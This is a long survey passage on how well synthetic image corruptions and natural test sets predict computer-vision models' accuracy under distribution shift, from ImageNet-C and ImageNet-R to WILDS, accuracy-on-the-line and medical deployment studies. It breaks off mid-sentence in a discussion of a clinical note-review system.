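*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) disputed the claim that robustness gains on synthetic corruptions do not carry over to natural variation. It introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. It also introduced DeepAugment, which creates altered training images by passing photographs through an image-processing network and disturbing the network's internal calculations. The table shows error rates in percent.

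| ResNet-50 training | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Ten times more labelled data | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | **53.2** |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 |

DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on renditions by 10.7 points and left ordinary error almost unchanged, so a general improvement in accuracy cannot explain the gain. The same combination raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 19 points, so the gain on renditions, which nobody had altered with a filter, was more than half as large. Adversarial training narrowed the gap between rendition error and ordinary error from 56.0 points to 43.5, but only because ordinary error rose more than rendition error did.

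To compare the synthetic filters more closely with real corruption, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every type of change that helped on ImageNet-C, including larger models, more training data and augmentation, also helped on real blur. They called ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". Blur is a favourable case for that conclusion because ImageNet-C has four blur filters. The experiment did not include real fog, snow or darkness.

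Their other two datasets gave much less support to the idea that robustness to synthetic corruptions predicts robustness to natural variation. One contained shopfronts from Google Street View, which a model had to sort into 20 types of business after training on images from the United States, Mexico and Canada. A ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2 percent of images similar to those it was trained on, 28.6 percent of those taken with an older camera and 56.7 percent of those from France. AugMix lowered the French error to 55.4 percent, but DeepAugment raised it to 59.1 percent. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, and changing the texture of the training images does not reproduce those differences. The other dataset contained photographs of clothing that varied in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the item was hidden. No treatment helped much more on these than its effect on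 ordinary performance would predict.

The two groups disagree less about the measurements than about how to summarize them. Taori and colleagues also analyzed ImageNet-R and reported an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix, close to the raw gain of 10.7. They also found an adversarially trained model with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7 on ImageNet-R, so adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy under shift. Hendrycks and colleagues showed that synthetic training can help with a natural shift, but not that it usually does. Their results suggest that it helps when the shift changes textures and fine detail, and does little when the objects themselves look different.

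### Street scenes in real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a far more favourable conclusion on a different task, semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They studied models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. They tested each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, and on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

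They scored models by mean intersection over union. For each class of object, this is the area where the model's outline and the true outline overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, and the results are averaged over classes. They used only severity 3, the middle level, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
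| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | **0.867** |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Models' worst scores among the 15 corruptions correlated slightly more strongly with their ACDC scores than their mean scores did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall result that researchers don't need to photograph difficult conditions. The results for fog and night don't support that conclusion. Scores on synthetic fog account for about 12 percent of the variation between models in real fog, so they would be little help in choosing a model for a foggy port. The low figure for night is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness filter makes images lighter.

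Oddly, synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. The frost filter lays a partly transparent picture of ice over the photograph, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that models may respond to this much as they do to fog. The result may also be partly luck. The study lists 26 combinations of architecture and network trained on Cityscapes, and with that many independent models, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.349 runs from about −0.04 to 0.65. For snow, it runs from about 0.72 to 0.94. The difference between snow and fog is therefore fairly secure, but the difference between frost and fog is not.

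### Why 0.76 and 0.24 can both be right

Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, whereas Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. The models in the street-scene study range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). Newer, generally better models score higher on both corrupted Cityscapes and ACDC, which produces a correlation even if neither test measures robustness specifically.

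A partial correlation shows how much this could matter. Let r_sn be the correlation between the synthetic and natural scores, and let r_so and r_no be the correlations of each with the ordinary score. The correlation that remains after removing the ordinary score is

$$r_{sn\cdot o}=\frac{r_{sn}-r_{so}\,r_{no}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{so}^2)(1-r_{no}^2)}}$$

A correlation of 0.759 between synthetic and natural scores (r_sn) is compatible with either a weak or a much stronger correlation after controlling for ordinary performance. If the two scores each correlated at 0.85 with ordinary performance, the remaining correlation would be only 0.13, lower than the figure from Taori and colleagues. If each correlated at 0.6, it would be 0.62.

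*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger study by the same research group, covers 76 segmentation models and reports some correlation between a model's ordinary score and its worst score under corruption, with clear exceptions. Models built on transformers, the type of network also used in language models, did only slightly better than older designs on ordinary images but much better on corrupted ones. Performance on ordinary images is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though this comparison used only ordinary and synthetically corrupted images, not ACDC.

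The natural shifts also differ. ACDC contains snow, which the synthetic test imitates with a filter. ImageNetV2 has no particular weather, blur or noise to distinguish it from ImageNet, so a model that has learned to ignore noise has no obvious advantage there. The tasks differ too, since a segmentation model has to find the edges of objects that fog or snow may hide, while a classifier only has to name what is in the picture.

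The raw correlation is the relevant one for someone choosing among finished models. A city that wants to label street scenes in snow needs the model that does this best, whether its advantage comes from general skill or special robustness. But the synthetic score helps the city choose only if it ranks the models better than the ordinary score does, so it adds nothing when both scores put them in the same order.

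Effective robustness is more informative for someone deciding whether to pay for robustness training. Suppose a supplier offers two versions of a model with the same ordinary accuracy, one of which was trained with augmentation that raised its ImageNet-C score by ten points. Taori and colleagues' results suggest that the buyer should expect little or no benefit on a shift like ImageNetV2, while Hendrycks and colleagues' results suggest a real benefit if the shift resembles blur or a change of texture. The buyer can't predict the model's level of accuracy under the shift from either kind of correlation.

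### Choosing corruptions that track natural shifts

If some corruptions predict better than others, a benchmark builder could choose those. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how far each pair of 40 corruptions overlaps. They trained one model on each corruption in the pair, then checked how much of the benefit carried over to the other corruption. Noise and blur, for example, overlap a good deal because both damage fine detail. A clustering program then used these overlaps to sort the 40 corruptions into six categories. Most are recognizable, such as blurs, changes in lighting, changes in colour, and movements or distortions of the image.

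They then generated thousands of small benchmarks by drawing corruptions at random from the categories. For each benchmark, they compared how much accuracy 21 models lost on it with how much the models lost on five natural test sets. The table gives the average correlations.

| Corruptions in the benchmark | Categories they come from | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.694 |
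| 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.740 |
| 18 | 6 | **0.748** |

Spreading the same number of corruptions over more categories raised the correlation, as did adding corruptions to each category. When Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions in the 12-corruption benchmarks so that some categories had many and others few, the mean correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. They therefore recommend including as many corruptions as possible, divided equally among all the categories. Their example benchmark, ImageNet-Syn2Nat, has 18 corruptions chosen to overlap as little as possible, and its mean correlation is also 0.748.

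Of the two older benchmarks Laugros and colleagues tested, ImageNet-C scored 0.702 and ImageNet-P, its companion test of image sequences, scored 0.650. The balanced 18-corruption benchmarks improve modestly on ImageNet-C, but the improvement depends on the natural test. On ImageNet-R, they averaged 0.707, against 0.565 for ImageNet-C and 0.437 for ImageNet-P. On ImageNetV2, they averaged 0.785, while ImageNet-C scored 0.857 and ImageNet-P scored 0.920. The researchers could not explain the reversal.

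Those ImageNetV2 figures are far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found with a similar set of corruptions and the same natural images, but the measures again differ. Laugros and colleagues used the drop in accuracy, which they chose because it is common in industry, rather than effective robustness. More accurate models tend to lose fewer points both on ImageNetV2 and under corruption. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that the models' ordinary accuracies were comparable, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a large network pretrained on a huge outside dataset, so differences in overall accuracy probably still contribute to the figures. They also used the same 21 models and five natural test sets to support their selection rules and to compare the resulting benchmark with older ones. A stricter test would apply the rules to natural shifts that were not used to develop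 them.

### Models trained on images and text

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on ImageNet alone. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from the web, and reports that it closed up to 75 percent of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shift. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out training set size as the cause of CLIP's effective robustness, since changing the size without changing the mix of images leaves effective robustness the same. This agrees with the earlier experiments on subsets of ImageNet.

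Synthetic tests would not have predicted CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared CLIP models with standard ImageNet models of the same design. All the CLIP models had better effective robustness on natural shifts, but they scored 11.8 points lower on average across the synthetic and adversarial tests. The standard ResNet-50 beat the CLIP version by 62.7 percent to 52.6 on ImageNetV2, where the images resemble the standard model's training data. On ImageNet-R, however, CLIP recognized 60.5 percent of the renditions and the standard model only 35.1 percent.

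CLIP may owe part of its advantage to having seen images like those in the tests. Wang and colleagues removed test images that closely resembled ones in YFCC100M, a public collection that supplied some of CLIP's training data. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on a set of synthetically restyled photographs. The problem affects synthetic benchmarks too. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web images, which include plenty of blur and JPEG compression. They propose six stranger distortions instead, on which the best models match or beat the best human observers. These distortions are better suited to testing how models handle the unexpected. But familiarity with blur helps models on users' blurry photographs, so it isn't a flaw in a benchmark meant to predict performance on them.

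Software alterations remain common in tests of newer vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), for example, applies 133 alterations to 11 models. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests 40 models on medical images with 18 kinds of simulated damage, such as the noise of a low-dose scan. Three radiologists set the severity levels.

The ranking from such a test may mostly reflect general ability. Average scores on the damaged images ranged from 23.2 percent for DeepSeek-VL2 to 64.5 percent for GPT-5, while the damage lowered scores by only 3.0 points on average, so a test on clean images would probably have ranked the models in much the same order.

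*WeatherReasonSeg* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests four systems that read a question and outline the object it describes. Half of the benchmark consists of existing photographs with weather effects added by software, using depth estimates, and the other half consists of real ACDC scenes. The scores below measure the average overlap between the system's outline and the true one, from 0 to 100. The synthetic scores are for weather of moderate severity.

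| System | Synthetic fog | Real fog | Synthetic snow | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-Zero | **50.9** | **40.6** | **45.7** | **36.8** |
| Seg-R1 | 47.8 | 30.9 | 44.2 | 29.4 |
| LISA | 40.7 | 18.9 | 37.4 | 14.9 |
| Grounded-SAM | 16.1 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 15.3 |

The top two systems keep their places, so a buyer looking only for the best one would choose correctly. LISA, however, leads Grounded-SAM by almost 25 points in synthetic fog and trails it by about five in real fog. The weather may not be the cause, because the two halves use different photographs and questions. LISA's developers also created the dataset behind the synthetic half, which may favour their system there. The reversal also depends on the scoring, since LISA stays ahead in real fog on a second measure, which pools the areas from all images and so gives large objects more weight. A clean test would need the same scenes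 and questions in clear, synthetic and real weather.

Better image generators may produce bad-weather scenes that look convincing but still differ from real ones. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a panel of vision-language models judged whether images showed the intended conditions. It accepted 93.3 percent of the rainy scenes that the generator Qwen had made from clear photographs, the same rate as for real rain. A comparison of internal representations of the images still found a gap between generated and real scenes, partly because street photographs taken on clear days and in bad weather differ in more than the weather.

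Synthetic corruptions also don't always need to look realistic. Agnihotri and colleagues note that their synthetic snow doesn't look like real snow, yet it had the highest correlation in their study. For ranking models, it matters more that the same models fail under the synthetic and real conditions. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robots. Simulators ranked the control models more accurately when the disturbances that did the most damage in simulation also did the most damage in reality.

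## Do test sets of natural images stand in for deployment?

Test sets of unaltered photographs avoid the question of whether fog added by software resembles real fog. But someone still has to choose which photographs to collect, and that choice limits what a buyer can learn from a score. ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and WILDS select their photographs in very different ways.

### Four ways to collect a test set

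ImageNetV2 is a test set built by repeating ImageNet's original procedure with as few changes as possible. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reported that accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. The models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of more than one point on the new one. The stable ranking is reassuring, but the drop in accuracy is worrying because few deployments resemble their benchmark as closely as ImageNetV2 resembles ImageNet.

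For ObjectNet, paid workers photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions that deliberately varied the rotation, viewpoint and room. Many of the objects belong to ImageNet categories but appear outside their usual surroundings. In 2019, leading classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. A classifier in a household robot would probably do better than it does on ObjectNet, because most chairs in a home, for example, stand upright in rooms where people keep chairs. ObjectNet is therefore better for exposing a dependence on familiar poses and backgrounds than for predicting accuracy in a home.

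ImageNet-A contains only natural photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. That network scores about zero by construction, and DenseNet-121, another network of the period, recognized about 2 percent of the images. These figures can't estimate accuracy in any deployment, because the test set excludes every image that the ResNet-50 got right. This selection also puts models that make the same mistakes as the ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

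WILDS comes closest to deployment, because Koh and colleagues split the data along changes that users encounter in practice. In Camelyon17, a model detects tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. In iWildCam, it identifies animals photographed by cameras at new sites. In FMoW, it classifies land use in satellite images from 2016 to 2018 after training on images from 2002 to 2013. Other WILDS datasets contain molecules, computer code and online comments.

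In some of the datasets, the same groups appear in training and testing, and the score is the model's accuracy on its worst group. On FMoW, one model was right 55.3 percent of the time in the Americas and 32.8 percent in Africa. An organization that maps African farmland needs the figure for Africa, because a worldwide average would overstate the model's accuracy there. But even a realistic split tests only one case. Camelyon17 measures accuracy at one new hospital, and the next hospital may stain and scan its slides differently.

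### A straight line across models

Models kept their order on ImageNetV2, and they might do so under other shifts too. To find out, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's ordinary accuracy with its accuracy under shift. For many shifts, the models lay close to a straight line once the researchers had rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, Φ⁻¹:

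$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})+b$$

The probit function converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. 50 percent becomes 0, about 84 percent becomes 1 and about 98 percent becomes 2, which stretches the scale near the top, where each further point is harder to gain. The slope a and intercept b differ between shifts. With an invented slope of 0.8 and intercept of −0.3, models with ordinary accuracies of 80, 90 and 95 percent would score about 65, 77 and 85 percent under shift, so all three would lose accuracy but keep the same ranking.

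The table gives R², which measures how closely the models followed a line and is 1 for a perfect fit. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small images in ten categories.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Software fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after earlier training on ImageNet | New camera sites | 0.881 |
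| iWildCam alone | New camera sites | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Where the fit was good, even simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding similar training images, lay on the same line as modern networks. Training a model for a shorter time moved it along the line but not off it, and so did training it on less data, as with Taori and colleagues' subsets of ImageNet.

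Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model that suggests why. Picture two classes as bell-shaped clouds of points with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. A classifier that separates them with a flat boundary, described by a vector of weights θ, has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift move the first centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, move the other to the opposite point, and multiply the spread by γ. Substituting these values gives

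$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second could scatter the models around that line, but in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so the term nearly vanishes. The result depends on the shift having nothing to do with what the models have learned. If an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ, the second term can be large and the line can disappear. (The creators of ImageNet-A did something similar when they selected images against one particular network.)

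Where accuracy under shift rises linearly with ordinary accuracy, a buyer can take the model that scores best on the ordinary test, since it is probably also the best under shift. An earlier result is consistent with this. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on DomainBed, a new collection of seven image datasets that each come from several sources. Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training data, did as well as the methods designed for unfamiliar sources when the researchers implemented it carefully.

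This is less helpful to a buyer who needs to know the level of accuracy, because estimating the slope and intercept requires labelled data collected under the shift in question. A buyer about to enter a new market usually has none.

### Where the line breaks

On Camelyon17, ordinary accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital had no linear relationship. Among models with an ordinary accuracy of 95 percent, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to about 95. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. Ordinary accuracy would have been almost useless for choosing among these models.

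Gaussian noise also gave a poor fit on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues tested an explanation. Their mathematical model implies that a line requires the shifted data to vary in the same pattern as the original data, apart from an overall change of scale. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together. When the researchers gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This supports their theory but doesn't make the line more useful in deployment, because real sensors don't produce noise with that pattern.

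Some of the apparent regularity may come from the choice of models. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied Camelyon17 with ten networks of the same design, each started from different random values. They retrained the last layer of each network for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained thousands of other last layers using a method that pushes each to rely on different features of the image.

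For many of the networks, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy on familiar slides and then fell, so the models that did best on familiar slides were not the best at the new hospital. Differences between networks hid this pattern when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models retrained for ten passes. They found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, including one in which a model sorts abstracts of scientific papers from a different period into 172 subjects.

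Many of these comparisons are between versions of the same model at different stages of training, so they matter more to a developer deciding when to stop training than to a buyer comparing finished products from different suppliers. But the developer's decision also limits the buyer's options, because if every supplier keeps the version with the best ordinary accuracy, versions that would have done better at a new hospital never reach the market.

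### Test sets that leave shortcuts intact

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps predict the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. If models often relied on such patterns, some of the best models on ordinary data would probably be among the worst under shift. The straight lines seem to show that this is rare. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the lines appear because most of the test sets contain no shift that would make such patterns harmful.

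Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with cows photographed on grass and camels photographed on sand. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model identifies the animal only by the background and another only by the animal's shape. The shape model is right 85 percent of the time on any background, while the background model is right whenever the animal appears on its usual background.

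| Test set | Animals on their usual background | Background model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95% | **95%** | 85% |
| New region, similar farms | 90% | **90%** | 85% |
| Mixed landscapes | 60% | 60% | **85%** |
| Cows on beaches, camels in meadows | 10% | 10% | **85%** |

The second test set looks like a robustness benchmark. Its photographs are natural and come from somewhere new, and the background model's accuracy drops five points. That model is still more accurate than the other, so a plot of the two would show higher ordinary accuracy going with higher accuracy under shift. Relying on the background becomes a disadvantage only when the usual background appears in fewer than 85 percent of the photographs.

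Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) state in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that, in general, a shifted test set can reveal reliance on a spurious correlation if the correlation reverses there, as in the last row, or becomes weak enough relative to the noise, as in the third row. They show that ordinary and shifted accuracy don't have a strong positive correlation on test sets with such a reversal. The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions, and calls a benchmark misspecified if it is supposed to test for spurious correlations but doesn't meet those conditions.

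Salaudeen and colleagues then audited widely used datasets, including those in DomainBed and WILDS. Most still showed accuracy on the line, so by this standard they can't be used to distinguish a model that ignores shortcuts from one that exploits them. The researchers list the few datasets that pass and suggest looking for more where an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the usual patterns. They also advise against averaging results over datasets, since the average can hide the results from the few informative ones.

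A close fit to a line suggests that a dataset contains no harmful reversal, but a poor fit doesn't prove that it contains one. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 gives a poor fit, for example, and the explanation that Miller and colleagues tested doesn't involve backgrounds or other shortcuts. A benchmark builder who discarded every dataset with a good fit might therefore keep some that are noisy but contain no harmful reversal.

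A misspecified benchmark can still match deployment well. If nearly all the cows that a farming app sees are on grass, the second row of the table matches its conditions better than the last row does, and the background model is the more accurate choice. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) gives some evidence that such cases are common, at least for tabular data such as survey records. Models that used every available feature outperformed models restricted to causes of the outcome, both on familiar data and in new domains. The study concludes that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real datasets on which those methods do better.

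In other deployments, the shortcut is sure to fail. Stanford HAI describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that learned to look for the tube would do well on any test set that included treated patients. In deployment, it would have to find undiagnosed patients, who have no tube. Anyone who knows when doctors use the X-ray can see this mismatch without surveying hospitals.

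### Searching inside a test set

Harmful shifts may also be present in a test set but invisible in its average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for them. They trained between several hundred and 4,200 models on each dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. A program then searched for a subset s, containing a fixed number S of examples, on which accuracy fell as ordinary accuracy rose:

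$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}},\ \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(s)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |s|=S$$

Trying every subset would take too long, so the program gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. The table lists the largest subset on which the correlation was still below −0.3.

| Shifted test data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
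|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 (Camelyon17) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 (Camelyon17) | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new camera site (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
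| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The paper's summary mentions subsets of more than half the test set, but only the chest X-ray subset is that large. The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 X-rays and −0.60 on the selected 55,000.

A search this thorough might find such subsets by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. They chose the examples using one group of models and measured the correlation on another group. When the two groups had entirely different architectures, the effect on the X-rays weakened but remained. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the method isn't just selecting difficult images.

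The correlation gives the direction of the trend but not its size. If better models do better on the X-rays as a whole but worse on 55,000 of them, they must do much better on the other 16,433. For each point of accuracy they gain on those, they can lose at most about 0.3 points on the 55,000 selected ones. A hospital that switched to the model with higher ordinary accuracy might therefore see slightly lower accuracy for most of its patients and much higher accuracy for the rest.

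### Does a deployed model ever meet these subsets?

Every image in a selected subset is real, and a model deployed at that site would receive similar images. But the mixture is artificial, because the program chose it to produce a negative correlation. In the weighted sum, OODSelect gives some real cases a weight of zero. The result describes a deployment only if the excluded cases are rare there.

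A wildlife camera on a path that animals use mostly at night could conceivably produce something like the selected subset. The selected bobcats are more often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones tend to be in the centre of the picture in daylight.

The X-rays are harder to interpret. Images labeled "Pleural Other", which covers some abnormalities of the lung lining, make up 61 percent of the full set and 68 percent of the subset. The proportions by sex and race also differ. These differences are statistically significant, but a seven-point difference doesn't identify a group of patients whom a hospital could treat separately. For photographs, the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the subsets apart. One suggestion for VLCS, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, was "x-ray or radiographic", and the researchers acknowledge that the descriptions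 were not reliable.

Salaudeen and colleagues answer that a subset can matter even if nobody can describe it, since models use many features that people can't see. They note that separate searches for smaller and larger subsets chose many of the same examples, which suggests that the subsets are not arbitrary. They also argue that a correlation can be harmful even if it holds on average, because a bias that exists in both the training data and the wider world keeps raising a model's average score while the model fails the people who don't fit the pattern. They recommend running OODSelect on new benchmarks and reporting results on the large subsets alongside the average.

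That is a good reason to use the subsets to find weaknesses, but not to predict accuracy at a site. Selecting an example requires the right answer and the responses of hundreds of models, so a hospital can't tell whether tomorrow's X-ray belongs to the subset. Labelling errors might also contribute, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer for a mislabelled image and be marked wrong. The near-zero correlation on the most difficult examples is evidence against labelling errors spread evenly over the data, but not against every kind of labelling error.

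The subsets may also matter less for newer models. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets, models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on the selected examples too, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They warn against interpreting this as robustness. The models had no special training on either set of examples, or may have seen both on the web, so neither set is clearly the familiar one. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, raise a similar doubt about recent gains on tests that use unfamiliar sources. Methods that start from web-trained models score much higher than earlier ones, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the methods themselves.

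### From ImageNet to practical tasks

People also use ImageNet scores to choose models for images that look nothing like ImageNet. They usually take a network trained on ImageNet and train it further on their own data, assuming that a network with a higher ImageNet score will be a better starting point. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this assumption with 19 networks, from AlexNet to recent designs, and six datasets that specialists had collected for practical purposes.

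The table covers networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70 percent. The last column gives the average gain on the practical task for every ten points gained on ImageNet. Each task has its own score, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Correlation | Gain per ten ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.44 | 0.5 |
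| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

On four of the six tasks, years of progress on ImageNet brought almost no improvement. The satellite task is a weak example because most of the networks already scored above 99 percent, but the eye task left room for improvement. Larger images, more augmentation and extra training data raised a ResNet-50 to 0.896 on the competition's measure of agreement with doctors, slightly ahead of the larger ResNet-152 at 0.890. The winning entry, which combined several models, reached 0.936.

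These correlations are low partly because they leave out the weakest networks. The trends look much stronger across all 19 networks, so AlexNet would still be a poor choice. The result also depends on the measure. For melanoma, accuracy followed ImageNet accuracy more closely than the competition's score did. But only 8.8 percent of the images showed melanoma, so a model could be right on over 90 percent of them without detecting any.

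The study doesn't contradict accuracy on the line, because it contains no shift between training and test data. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of practical data, and even the camera-trap test photographs came from sites in the training data. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a high score on data like the buyer's own is a better guide than a high score on ImageNet.

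In 2019, Kornblith and other researchers found that models' performance on ImageNet correlated strongly with their performance on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues later traced all 12 datasets to the web, so the correlation is limited evidence that ImageNet ranks models correctly for other tasks. A more recent comparison, which Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, found that six well-known advances on ImageNet brought similar gains on ImageNot, another large image collection. Progress on ImageNet carries over to some new data, but apparently less to images from microscopes, clinics and satellites.

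The problem persists with newer models. *BioBench* (2025) compared 46 modern networks, including some trained on images with captions, on three ecology tasks: naming species (many of them rare), recognizing animal behaviour in drone video, and inferring traits from specimens. Above about 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a better ImageNet score no longer predicted better results on these tasks. Fang and colleagues had found some benefit from broader training data. A large CLIP model beat all their earlier networks on four of the six tasks, but when they held the architecture fixed, CLIP's training data helped on only three.

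Practical datasets were better guides to one another than ImageNet was. Fang and colleagues tried to predict each network's score on one task from its ImageNet accuracy and its average score on the other five. The average added significant information for every task except satellite images, even though cassava leaves, skin lesions and proteins have little in common.

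## How far does accuracy fall when medical AI goes into use?

Medicine has the best evidence on how models perform after deployment, because hospitals usually find out later whether a prediction was right. If a model flags a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the records will normally show whether the patient developed it. Many hospitals also use the same model, so researchers can compare its performance across sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 US hospitals were using a single sepsis model in August 2025. Medicine also had standard measures of diagnostic accuracy before deep learning.

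### Stored data, live use and effects on patients

Reports of a drop in accuracy often fail to distinguish three kinds of study. External validation runs a finished model on stored data from another hospital, as Camelyon17 does with tissue slides. A prospective study runs the model on new patients as they arrive, so the data can include blurred scans and late laboratory results. An impact study compares what happens to patients, or to the staff who treat them, with and without the model.

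*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses cases or raises false alarms, was 0.92 for current side effects on 263 stored notes. When the system ran silently on 884 new notes over three months, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The researchers attribute the fall to changes in the patients and in how doctors wrote their notes, but their figures don't separate the two. They then randomized the order in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system. With it, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and the staff's answers were more accurate. The system was therefore useful to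 staff despite the large drop in its score, but the experiment didn't measure its effect on patients.

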